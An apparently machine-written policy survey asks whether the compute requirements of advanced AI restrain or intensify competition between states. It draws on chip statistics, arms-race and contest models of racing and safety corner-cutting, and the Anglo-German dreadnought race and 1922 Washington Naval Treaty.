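# Do the Compute Requirements of Advanced AI Limit How Intensely States Compete?

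## What compute is, and how it could limit competition between states

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), *compute* means the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. The most capable systems need a great deal of it, and most of the chips are in a few countries, mainly the United States and, far behind it, China. Both governments expect AI to matter for military power and now treat access to chips as a national security issue. How the need for compute affects competition between states is disputed. It might hold states back, because computing power on this scale is expensive and slow to build. It might make them compete harder, because chips give their owners an advantage that others cannot easily copy. Or it might reduce the number of states that can compete without changing how intensely the rest do.

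### Chips, operations and models

*AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines an AI chip as a processor that is fast and efficient at the calculations AI needs, at the expense of other kinds. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that most of those calculations can run at the same time, so a chip designed for parallel work easily outperforms an ordinary processor. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. A single company in Taiwan manufactures nearly all such chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research institute Epoch AI.

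The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. No publicly known model had reached that size when *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described the order. The largest runs probably passed it in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At that speed, one chip would need more than 3,000 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 20,000 chips would need about two months. In practice the run would take longer, because chips don't stay at full speed.

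Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert any stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts one H100 as about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It estimates that the roughly 800,000 Ascend chips China's Huawei produced in 2025 came to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 450,000 to 620,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million. The unit is crude because it measures arithmetic speed but not memory or the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents, on an index that includes both, grew 4.6-fold in a year when plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

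Developers create a model by training it, which means passing enormous quantities of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or perform a task. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. Running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen, by Sastry and colleagues' estimate, but a service with millions of users needs a great many copies, and Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90 per cent of its workload. An army with a few dozen chips could run a published or stolen model, but it could not run ten thousand copies at once or train the model's successor. Since late 2024, developers have also used more inference compute to improve results on hard problems, by letting models reason for longer before they answer. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues,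 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, connects this change with the possibility that compute becomes an essential national resource.

A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time, as GPT-4's was in 2023. By late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 at roughly a tenth of the training cost, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Part of the saving came from better chips, and the rest from greater algorithmic efficiency, which yields more capability from a given amount of compute. DeepSeek also published the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone with enough chips can run. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Closed models can also help latecomers through distillation,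 in which a laboratory trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers to, say, a million questions. The smaller model gains some of the stronger one's ability at lower cost.

General AI means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. By contrast, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, can only play Go. Many of the strongest claims about military consequences concern general AI or the superintelligence that might follow it, and nobody knows when either will come. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which experts gave even odds that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many now expect it within a decade and that a few maintain it is already here.

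### Breadth and intensity

The breadth of a competition is the number of states that can take part, and its intensity is how hard they compete. The two are easily confused because "limiting the race" could mean reducing either. Suppose the entry cost, the fixed amount a state must spend before it can compete, reduces the number of competitors from twenty to two. The competition is then much narrower, but the remaining two states may compete as hard as before, or harder.

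Intensity has three parts, which can change independently. One is effort, the resources a state spends. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a test for an arms race, which Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied to AI. Military spending in two or more states must grow abnormally fast, above 10 per cent a year in real terms where 4 to 5 per cent is normal, and the rivalry itself must drive the growth. Military AI did not meet the test. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. But it is doubtful whether defence budgets are still the right place to look, because companies pay for most AI development. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. An observer has to track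 both military and private spending, then find some sign that a foreign rival, and not the market, prompted it. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which of them matter, that a selective choice can support any story.

Haste is the risk a state accepts for speed. It shows when developers skip tests, officials waive safety rules and systems go into service early. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. Cut corners are therefore evidence of haste, but the haste does not always come from competition between states.

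Coercion covers sanctions, sabotage and force. Sanctions are the easiest part of intensity to observe, because governments publish them with a date. In October 2022 the United States put the leading AI chips and the machines that make them under export controls, which are laws that forbid sales abroad or require a license for them. China later restricted exports of raw materials used in chipmaking. Sabotage is much harder to observe, and a count of known cases would probably be too low.

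A state can score high on all of this without wanting a confrontation. In a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Scharre thinks the term fits military AI better than "arms race" does. Intensity also differs from the likelihood of war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that arms races do not reliably lead to war; much depends on the underlying rivalry, whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether each side is really reacting to the other.

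### How a compute requirement could restrain states

Compute limits competition most simply by keeping poorer states out. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, calls massive compute the "cost of entry" for training frontier models, and a large data centre can cost several billion dollars. Published ideas and data spread at almost no cost, while a chip can serve only one user at a time and its owner can refuse access. This exclusion lowers the breadth of competition imperfectly, because open weights and distillation let an outsider run a model fairly close to the frontier without having paid to create it. CNAS expects that advanced capabilities will start with a few developers and may then spread fast.

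Rising costs could also lead the remaining states to compete less intensely. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. At those rates, the hardware cost of a leading training run roughly triples each year. No government could sustain that growth in spending for long, and one might settle for second place, or for an agreement, before it ran out of money. This argument is weaker because governments have mostly not had to pay these costs. As long as companies and their investors pay, and customers repay some of the money, the strain on a state's budget may stay small.

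Money also cannot buy chips that have not been made yet, and even companies with budgets in the billions have waited months or years for large orders. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and a new site needs permits and a grid connection. Pruet and colleagues write that "computing needs set timescales." To illustrate what general AI might require, they use a training run 2,500 times larger than any so far. If the largest runs kept doubling every six months, developers would reach that size in a little under six years. If runs grew only as fast as the computing power of new chips, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, it would take more than eight years. Rising algorithmic efficiency would shorten both periods. The delay matters for the intensity of competition because a government that believes it has time to respond has less reason to strike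 first or take some other drastic step.

Finally, rivals could count large stocks of chips, and so limit them by agreement. Sastry and colleagues stress that the hardware can be detected and measured, and that few companies produce it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices, attached to the chips, that could block a large training run until several states had approved it. Other writers doubt that arms control can work for AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) finds traditional arms control ill-suited to general AI. Part of this disagreement is about what to count. Software and its abilities are hard to measure, whereas chips are not, and a chip count would at least put a ceiling on what a state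 could train. However, it would not reveal what the state was training. Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show which model runs inside, and some sites may be underground or inside other industrial plants.

### How it could make them compete harder

If few states can build the strongest systems, competition among them could intensify, because a lead is harder to copy and therefore more valuable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes an extreme version of this argument in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He says that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, so the United States must win. Two governments that believe this have reason to spend more and test less, even if it is false.

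Concentrated supply creates bottlenecks that states can fight over. IAPS estimates that Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chips, and that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 per cent of leading-edge logic chips. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A state that controls one of these bottlenecks can deny chips to a rival, which then has a motive to retaliate, smuggle chips, or threaten the bottleneck itself. IAPS compares compute with oil and cites the American embargo of 1941 against Japan as proof that governments can control a strategic resource. The embargo also suggests that such control can provoke retaliation, since Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months later.

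Data centres the size of several football fields, with large power supplies, are easy for both arms inspectors and military planners to spot. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) models a country's AI power as dependent on its total computing capacity, so a competitor may try to stop that capacity from growing. Whether an attack would make sense depends on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues imagine two states, one leading and the other permanently behind. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker state loses by attacking and can tolerate waiting. If a small lead could abruptly become decisive, waiting may look worse than the damage from a pre-emptive strike, and the leader's computing capacity is the obvious target.

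### The view that compute matters little

All seven mechanisms depend on the assumption that military advantage requires large amounts of compute, which may be wrong. Much military AI is narrow. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, for example, needs far less compute than a frontier training run. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, concede that specialised military systems may need other controls because they use so little compute.

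A separate argument holds that the main constraint is armed forces' ability to absorb AI. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects effective military use of AI to require some organisational change. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a man with his jaw wired shut in front of a feast. Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", which the side with the better organisational culture will win. On this view, more chips would change little until the institutions changed. Developments in AI are more likely to weaken the argument from narrow systems, because general models are taking over specialised work, and Pruet and colleagues already see the boundary between narrow and general systems blurring.

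### What each kind of evidence can test

Theory can show which assumptions about cost and the value of a lead produce restraint, and which produce more intense competition. The history of earlier expensive weapons can show whether cost reduced the number of competitors, their effort, or neither. Estimates of how much compute frontier and general AI require help show how high the entry cost is, and the rate at which a given capability gets cheaper helps show how long that cost will exclude states. Chip counts show which states it excludes today. The export controls on China come closest to a natural experiment, since they show how a determined state responds when a rival restricts its supply. Records of military use help test the claim that compute matters little. What governments spend, forbid and threaten is the most direct evidence of how intensely they compete. Simulations and expert forecasts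 can show only what players and experts expect states to do, which matters most for situations without precedent.

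## What theory predicts when a military technology is expensive

Political scientists who study military innovation mostly ask which states adopt a new technology and how soon. Models of arms races deal with how much rivals spend, and more recent models cover the precautions rivals skip in order to win. High cost has a fairly clear effect on adoption, but its effect on spending varies by model, and it can make rivals either more or less careful.

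### Who can afford to adopt

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz applied his adoption capacity theory to AI, having developed it for earlier military innovations. The theory holds that how fast an innovation spreads, and how it affects the balance of power, depend on the money and organisational capacity states need to adopt it. How much money they need depends on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. They also need an organisation that can change, because a new weapon may alter what an armed force considers its main task or threaten the status of its leaders, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both. Few states can pay for them, and the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.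 Even the British navy, which invented the carrier in 1918, at first used its aircraft mainly as spotters for other ships, while the American and Japanese navies worked out how to use the carrier as a mobile airfield.

Horowitz treats compute as a hardware cost. The more it costs to create a militarily useful algorithm, the higher the barrier to entry. This barrier protects states that can train new systems, but it does little to stop others from copying or stealing finished ones, because they are software. If chips keep getting cheaper, he expects countries with advanced technology companies to gain access quickly. If training stays too expensive for companies in most countries, AI will spread only through espionage or deliberate transfers, such as trade or agreements between governments. The first users will then keep their advantage for longer.

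He considers two scenarios. In one, military AI grows out of commercial products. Companies everywhere have reasons to imitate each other, so firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could lead or follow closely, and no state would hold a lead in quality for long. Armed forces with equally good systems might then try to outnumber each other. This world would resemble the many-sided rivalry over steel, chemicals and electricity around 1900 more than the space race, which had two competitors. In the other, the most important military systems, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, have no civilian counterpart. Other states would find such systems hard to copy, particularly if they came from a breakthrough that took a great deal of compute, and competition would mostly involve the United States, China and Russia.

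Frontier models fit neither scenario well because they are commercial, which in this theory speeds their spread, and extremely expensive to train, which slows it. Horowitz gives the commercial effect more weight and expects relatively fast diffusion even where commercial AI needs a lot of hardware. But he was writing in 2018 about narrow AI, which then needed much less compute than frontier models do now. He sets general AI aside, remarking only that being first would matter if it locked in military or economic leadership. He thinks a lead that large is unlikely.

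Horowitz concludes that slow and fast diffusion both produce security dilemmas. When a technology spreads slowly, each state fears that a rival will gain a lead it can't quickly copy, so it hurries to develop and deploy its own. When a technology spreads fast, each state feels it has to race just to keep up. If so, a high barrier to entry would reduce the number of competitors but leave the rest with as much reason to compete as before. The argument is plausible but short, and it gives no way to tell which motive for haste is stronger. Horowitz adds that states will assume the worst because they can't observe a rival's progress in AI the way they could watch a carrier being built. That is less true of frontier AI, since a large data centre is about as hard to hide as a shipyard.

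### Expense as a brake

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, gave expense a much larger role in the best-known model of an arms race. In his model, a state's level of arms, x, changes over time according to the equation

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

The more arms the rival has, y, the faster the state arms, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The more arms the state itself has, x, the slower it arms, and a measures the strength of this effect, which Richardson used to stand for fatigue and expense. The last term, g, covers the grievances and ambitions that would lead the state to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The rival follows the same equation with x and y exchanged. *Lewis F Richardson*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reports some statistical evidence that models of this type describe the military spending of pairs such as India and Pakistan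 well.

If the two states are alike, their arms stop growing where g = (a − k)x, which gives a resting level of g/(a − k). With k = 0.8 and g = 1, the level is 5 when a = 1 and 2.5 when a = 1.2. Raising the burden, a, by a fifth halves the level of arms because it doubles the margin by which the burden exceeds the reaction to the rival, k. If a is below k, there is no resting level, and both states keep arming until something outside the model stops them.

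A heavier burden on one state is enough to reduce both arsenals. If a rises to 1.2 in one state and stays at 1 in the other, the first settles at about 3.2 and the second at about 3.6, instead of 5 each. The second state arms less because its rival's arsenal is smaller. In this model, a government that made compute more expensive for its rival would end up with a smaller arsenal itself.

This is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that expensive compute restrains states, but it depends on k staying the same. If high costs also make a lead harder to copy, a state has reason to react more strongly to its rival's build-up. Suppose a rises to 1.2 as before and k rises from 0.8 to 1.0. The resting level then returns to 5, because the rise in k cancels the effect of the rise in a. Richardson's model also assumes that states react automatically, without considering what arms are worth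 to them or whether a smaller effort would do.

### The same money for less compute

In a contest model named after the economist Gordon Tullock, n equal states compete for a prize worth V, the value of leading in military AI. Each state buys compute at a unit cost c, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the compute bought. A state keeps buying until one more unit would cost more than it adds to the expected prize. Each state therefore buys V(n − 1)/(n²c) units and spends V(n − 1)/n². Total spending is V(n − 1)/n, which does not depend on the unit cost.

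For example, if two states compete for a prize worth 100 and compute costs 1 per unit, each buys 25 units. If the price doubles, each buys 12.5 units and still spends 25. More expensive compute reduces how much states buy, which probably slows the technology, but it doesn't change how much they spend on the rivalry.

Richardson's equation gives a different answer from the contest model because its burden term holds down arms whatever the rival does. In the contest model, only relative quantities matter, so a price rise that affects everyone equally doesn't change the odds or the incentive to spend. The contest model is probably the better description of a rivalry over who is ahead. It fits less well if a system becomes useful only above some absolute size, as could be true of general AI. A state that must reach that size to gain anything will spend more as compute gets more expensive, until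 it gives up.

How much states spend depends less on the price of compute than on how strongly additional compute improves their odds of winning. If those odds depend on the square root of each state's compute, two equal states together spend 0.25V, where V is the value of winning, instead of the 0.50V they would spend if the odds were proportional to compute. States spend more if they believe a small lead will be decisive, even if chip prices stay the same.

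Unequal costs do reduce spending. Two states with the same unit cost spend 0.50V in total. The total falls to 0.44V if one pays twice as much per unit as the other, and to 0.22V if it pays seven times as much. In both unequal cases the two states spend equal amounts, but the state with the lower cost gets more compute for its money, so it wins two times in three at a cost ratio of 1:2 and seven times in eight at 1:7. The disadvantaged state spends less because more money would hardly change its chances, and the favoured state can spend less too.

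In this model, the incentive for coercion rises as effort falls, so the decline in effort does not imply a calmer rivalry. After paying for its compute, the favoured state can expect to gain 0.25V when costs are equal and 0.77V when its rival's are seven times higher. It would therefore pay up to 0.52V for sanctions, sabotage or anything else that raised its rival's costs that much. This is slightly more than both states together spend on compute when their costs are equal.

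### Fewer states and a larger prize

When n states compete, each expects to gain V/n² after paying for its compute. If entering the contest also costs F, states enter as long as V/n² is at least F. With V = 100, four states enter if F is 5, and two enter if F is 20.

| Prize (V) | Entry cost (F) | States that enter | Outlay per state | Total outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 23.75 | 95 |
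| 100 | 20 | 2 | 45 | 90 |
| 150 | 20 | 2 | 57.5 | 115 |
| 180 | 20 | 3 | 60 | 180 |

Making entry four times as expensive halves the number of competing states but lowers total spending by only 5, because each remaining state spends almost twice as much as before. Most of that increase comes from the higher entry cost. Spending on compute also rises, from 18.75 to 25 per state, because each state has a better chance of winning and more reason to buy compute.

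The example has so far held the prize at 100, but a lead is probably worth more when fewer states can copy it. With two states competing, a prize of 110 is enough to bring total spending back to 95, and a prize of 150 raises it to 115. At 180, a third state finds it worthwhile to enter despite the cost, and the three together spend the full value of the prize.

In the contest model, entry costs reliably reduce the number of competitors. They also reduce total effort slightly if the value of winning stays the same, but total effort increases if exclusivity raises that value even modestly. For compute, how much exclusivity raises the value of winning depends on how long a lead lasts before others match it, which the model takes as given.

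### Haste

The models so far leave out the risk of a disaster. Race models add one that would harm every competitor, and they let each competitor trade safety for a better chance of winning.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which falls to zero when µ reaches en. With µ and e both at 1, the probability is 50 per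 cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

An entry cost that reduces the number of teams should therefore reduce haste. Compute could also help by raising µ, the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting. If the number of chips largely decides who is ahead, a team gains little by skipping a test. But rising enmity can cancel the benefit of having fewer teams. If the number of teams, n, falls from four to two while enmity, e, doubles from 0.5 to 1, their product en stays the same, and so does the risk. The larger prize causes the same problem in the contest.

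Having fewer teams can increase the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then cut corners, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be a weak one. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 3 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

The risk also depends on what the competitors know. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when none of them knew any team's capability, including their own. With two teams and µ and e both at 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent once each team knows its own capability or everyone's. Later work is more favourable to openness. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads in performance greatly increase the chance of victory.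 *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises an earlier version of that paper as finding that revealing capabilities lowers the risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. States that can photograph each other's data centres can hardly be as ignorant as Armstrong's teams, so the comparison between partial and full knowledge is more useful.

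Expensive compute is also likely to leave some states behind. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that gain knowledge of a dangerous technology at random intervals. In each period, a state either waits or deploys what it has. A more powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that waits long enough learns enough for the technology to be safe. Losing is worse the greater the enmity between the two states, but a disaster is always worse than losing.

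The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a state that is behind gambles on deploying early if the two rivals are very hostile to each other and its own technology is fairly capable. In that case, the risk to both would fall if it caught up. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who is losing but still close enough to win by taking a short cut. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard's technology is too poor to give it much of a chance, it waits. On this account, a compute barrier that shuts a state out almost completely would reduce haste, but one that leaves a hostile and competent rival somewhat behind could produce more haste than equality would. If the rivals were less hostile, being somewhat behind would produce less haste than equality.

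Stafford and colleagues' model puts no cost on effort, and knowledge arrives at the same rate whatever a state spends. They suggest, without testing it formally, that if competing became very expensive, a state might rush to deploy a dangerous technology just to end the race and stop paying for it. They expect this to be rare, because governments struggle to convert large parts of their economies into research and can usually spend the money on other sources of strength. Compute may be an exception, since money buys it more directly than any other part of AI research. Even so, a state that could leave the race with little loss would have no need to risk deploying a dangerous technology.

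The model by Jensen and colleagues comes closest to the question because its competitors buy compute at a price and divide it between performance and safety. As in the Tullock contest, a competitor's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Performance grows at a rate β with the compute devoted to it, and safety at a rate α. The parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes to achieve as performance rises. When the competitors are identical, a higher price for compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

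Suppose, for example, that α and β are both 0.5, so that the threshold for θ is 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling the compute spent on both purposes multiplies a competitor's odds of avoiding disaster by about 0.84. Extra compute lowers the odds, so a higher price helps. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.19, and a higher price does harm. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how compute improves safety than on how it improves performance. It is therefore unknown whether a higher price would help or do harm for real systems.

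Their results for unequal prices match the picture of the frustrated laggard. A large enough subsidy to one competitor makes a safe outcome almost certain, since nobody else can keep up and the winner can be careful without losing its lead. A small subsidy can make the outcome less safe. Chip export controls raise one side's costs instead of lowering the other's, but weak controls seem to carry the same risk. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, his own summary of the paper, Jensen doubts that changing prices alone is a promising way to improve safety. He prefers discounts for developers that pass a safety audit.

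These results assume that competitors can't enter or leave, so a high price never reduces their number. They also assume a fixed prize. If being first to build advanced AI were valuable even without a rival, a large subsidy would no longer guarantee safety. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer at a finite number of points but did not prove them.

### Who pays, and for what

In all these models, the competitor that wants the prize also pays the cost of competing. In AI, companies rather than states pay most of that cost. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of US GDP.

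In Richardson's equation, if private money halves the burden a state feels, so that a falls from 1.2 to 0.6 while k stays at 0.8, the resting level disappears because the state feels too little of the expense to stop its build-up. This effect could end suddenly. If investors lost confidence, a government that wanted the build-out to continue would have to pay for much more of it, and the expense would begin to restrain its spending as the model describes.

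Companies also have different goals from states. CNAS (2026) lists four markets where AI developers hope to earn money: businesses, consumers, governments and their own internal use of AI. Only one of these involves a state, so modelling a country as a single competitor would mean mistaking commercial growth for a more intense arms race. CNAS also expects business and government customers to be more risk-averse than consumers, so a developer's caution may depend as much on its customers as on how close a foreign rival is.

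The contest model also simplifies by assuming that a state can buy as much compute as it wants at a cost of c per unit. When the supply of chips can't grow for a year or two, a larger prize only makes states pay more for the same total quantity. A government that wants a bigger share must then build factories, which is slow, or deny chips to its rival. The models of haste leave out denial, although it may be cheaper than outspending a rival and safer than deploying an untested system.

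None of these models includes the price of compute, free entry and the risk of disaster together. Jensen and colleagues' model includes price and disaster risk, while the contest model with an entry cost includes price and free entry. A compute requirement works through all three at once, so their combined effect could differ from what any one model predicts. The formal models also omit the organisational obstacles that Horowitz emphasises, and assume that a state can turn compute into military advantage without changing how its forces work. Battleships and nuclear weapons, which governments funded directly, fit the models' assumptions better than AI does.

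## What earlier costly weapons did to competition between states

Battleships and nuclear weapons offer a test of whether expense reduces competition between states, because both were among the most expensive things a government could buy. Cost slowed some programmes and kept some states out of the competition. But the states that stayed in often competed intensely, and they tended to put money saved on one weapon into another.

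### The battleship race of 1906 to 1914

In December 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which was about three knots faster than earlier battleships and had ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four. It made all existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany had been building a fleet to challenge Britain since 1898 and now had to start again with the larger type. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted Germany to have two large warships for every three British ones. According to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), he hoped that a fleet of this size would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power.

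Each of Germany's first four dreadnoughts cost about 37.5 million gold marks, or roughly £1.8 million at the time, according to the website Weapons and Warfare. Thirteen of them would have cost about as much as the whole German navy spent in 1913. Later ships were larger and more expensive. *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023) finds that Britain's naval budget rose from £22.3 million in 1898 to £51.6 million in 1914, and from 1.2 to just over 2 per cent of national product. The British government raised taxes partly to pay for this, which led to a constitutional crisis.

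Germany could not keep up with Britain in building dreadnoughts. Until 1913 its central government could tax consumption but not wealth, so it borrowed to pay for half of its new dreadnoughts, according to 1914-1918-online's *Arms race prior to 1914, armament policy*. Germany also needed a large army because it bordered France and Russia. In 1913 it spent £78.3 million on its army and £23.8 million on its navy. Britain spent £48.8 million on its navy, even though its total defence budget was about a quarter smaller than Germany's.

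German shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 per cent after 1911. According to Weir's *The Origins of German Seapower* (1982), the German parliament began putting the army first again in 1912. By Skold's figures, the navy received 66 per cent of the growth in German defence spending in 1911, 9 per cent in 1912 and 2 per cent in 1913. When war began, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers (a faster type with thinner armour) in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. The German navy's growth slowed much as Richardson's expense term would predict, but German military spending as a whole did not slow, and army budgets were rising across much of Europe.

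| Army spending, £ million | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 | Growth, 1911 to 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 46.9 | 52.1 | 78.3 | 67% |
| Austria-Hungary | 22.4 | 25.4 | 34.4 | 54% |
| Italy | 14.7 | 18.7 | 25.3 | 72% |
| Russia | 58.1 | 67.6 | 75.8 | 30% |
| France | 40.5 | 43.4 | 44.2 | 9% |
| Britain | 27.6 | 28.1 | 28.3 | 3% |

The figures come from 1914-1918-online's article on the arms race and are not adjusted for inflation. Army spending in the first four countries grew by more than 10 per cent in both years, the rate Wallace's test requires for an arms race, although part of Italy's increase paid for a war in Libya. The British naval budget had grown by an average of 5.6 per cent a year since 1899, so by that standard the competition at sea was less intense than the later build-up on land. The price of battleships did not cause the build-up on land, which came after a crisis over Morocco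 in 1911 and during wars in the Balkans. But it forced Germany to make a choice, and instead of competing less, Germany competed harder against France and Russia.

The price also did not keep many states out. Austria-Hungary, Italy, France and Russia had built dreadnoughts or had them under construction by 1914. Turkey could not build its own, so it paid heavily for two from British shipyards, including one that Brazil had originally ordered. Britain seized both when war began. States that could not match the Royal Navy ship for ship also looked for cheaper ways to offset its lead. Germany, for example, invested in mines, submarines and better gunnery.

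Britain repeatedly sought an agreement to limit the cost of staying ahead at sea. In 1909 Germany offered to build warships more slowly if Britain first promised to remain neutral in any war on the continent. Britain refused, because neutrality could have allowed Germany to defeat France and Russia. The last serious talks failed in 1912 over the same issue. Both governments were short of money for ships and could count each other's fleets, but this was not enough to produce an agreement.

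The slowdown in German warship building brought some relief. Skold argues that Britain had effectively won the race by 1912, after which Germany became more conciliatory. But falling behind also made some German leaders fatalistic. In October 1913 Tirpitz feared that his whole fleet policy had been in vain and, in his biographer Patrick Kelly's paraphrase, that Germany "might have to roll the dice in a war." The Italian and Austro-Hungarian navies, Germany's allies at the time, expected to win in the Mediterranean in 1914 or 1915 but not after that, because France's new dreadnoughts would be ready. This resembles the frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, which gambles because it expects to lose if it waits.

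Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war. 1914-1918-online's article on the naval race concludes that it fed a panic among German elites, without which Germany would not have taken such risks in July 1914, but did not cause the decision for war. The encyclopedia's article on the wider arms race holds that the naval race directly helped draw Britain in. Skold sees at most an indirect link, because the war began in the Balkans and Britain had other reasons to defend Belgium. An indirect link seems more likely. Tirpitz's gloom is good evidence of the mood in the navy, but the navy did not make the decision to go to war.

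### The Washington treaty of 1922

Ten years after the Anglo-German talks failed, the cost of battleships helped produce an agreement. The United States, Britain and Japan ended the First World War with plans for even larger ships. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the national budget, Britain had heavy war debts, and the US Congress was reluctant to pay for the fleet it had approved in 1916. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap nearly 1.9 million tons of large warships, some built and some only planned.

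The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battle cruisers each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed not to start building new ones for ten years. The treaty had no inspectors, but it could work without them because a battleship took years to build, in a shipyard that foreign observers could watch, and because the text defined exactly how to measure a ship's tonnage.

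Battleships had been just as easy to count in 1912, however, and were already expensive. The main difference was political. In 1912 Germany had asked for British neutrality in a war that could have decided who controlled Europe. The 1922 agreement required much smaller concessions. The United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made a smaller fleet acceptable to Japan. Britain and Japan also knew that the United States could outbuild them if the talks failed. This fits the contest model, in which a large difference in costs reduces what both competitors spend.

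Competition then moved to cruisers, which were smaller and faster warships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a state could build. Navies treated the maximum size as a target. Japan began twelve heavy cruisers between 1922 and 1928, and Britain and Australia began fifteen between 1924 and 1928. A conference in Geneva broke down in 1927 because the British and Americans could not agree about cruisers, and the three largest navies accepted no limits on the size of their cruiser fleets until 1930. The original treaty had also let the United States and Japan each turn two unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. Japan's two, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

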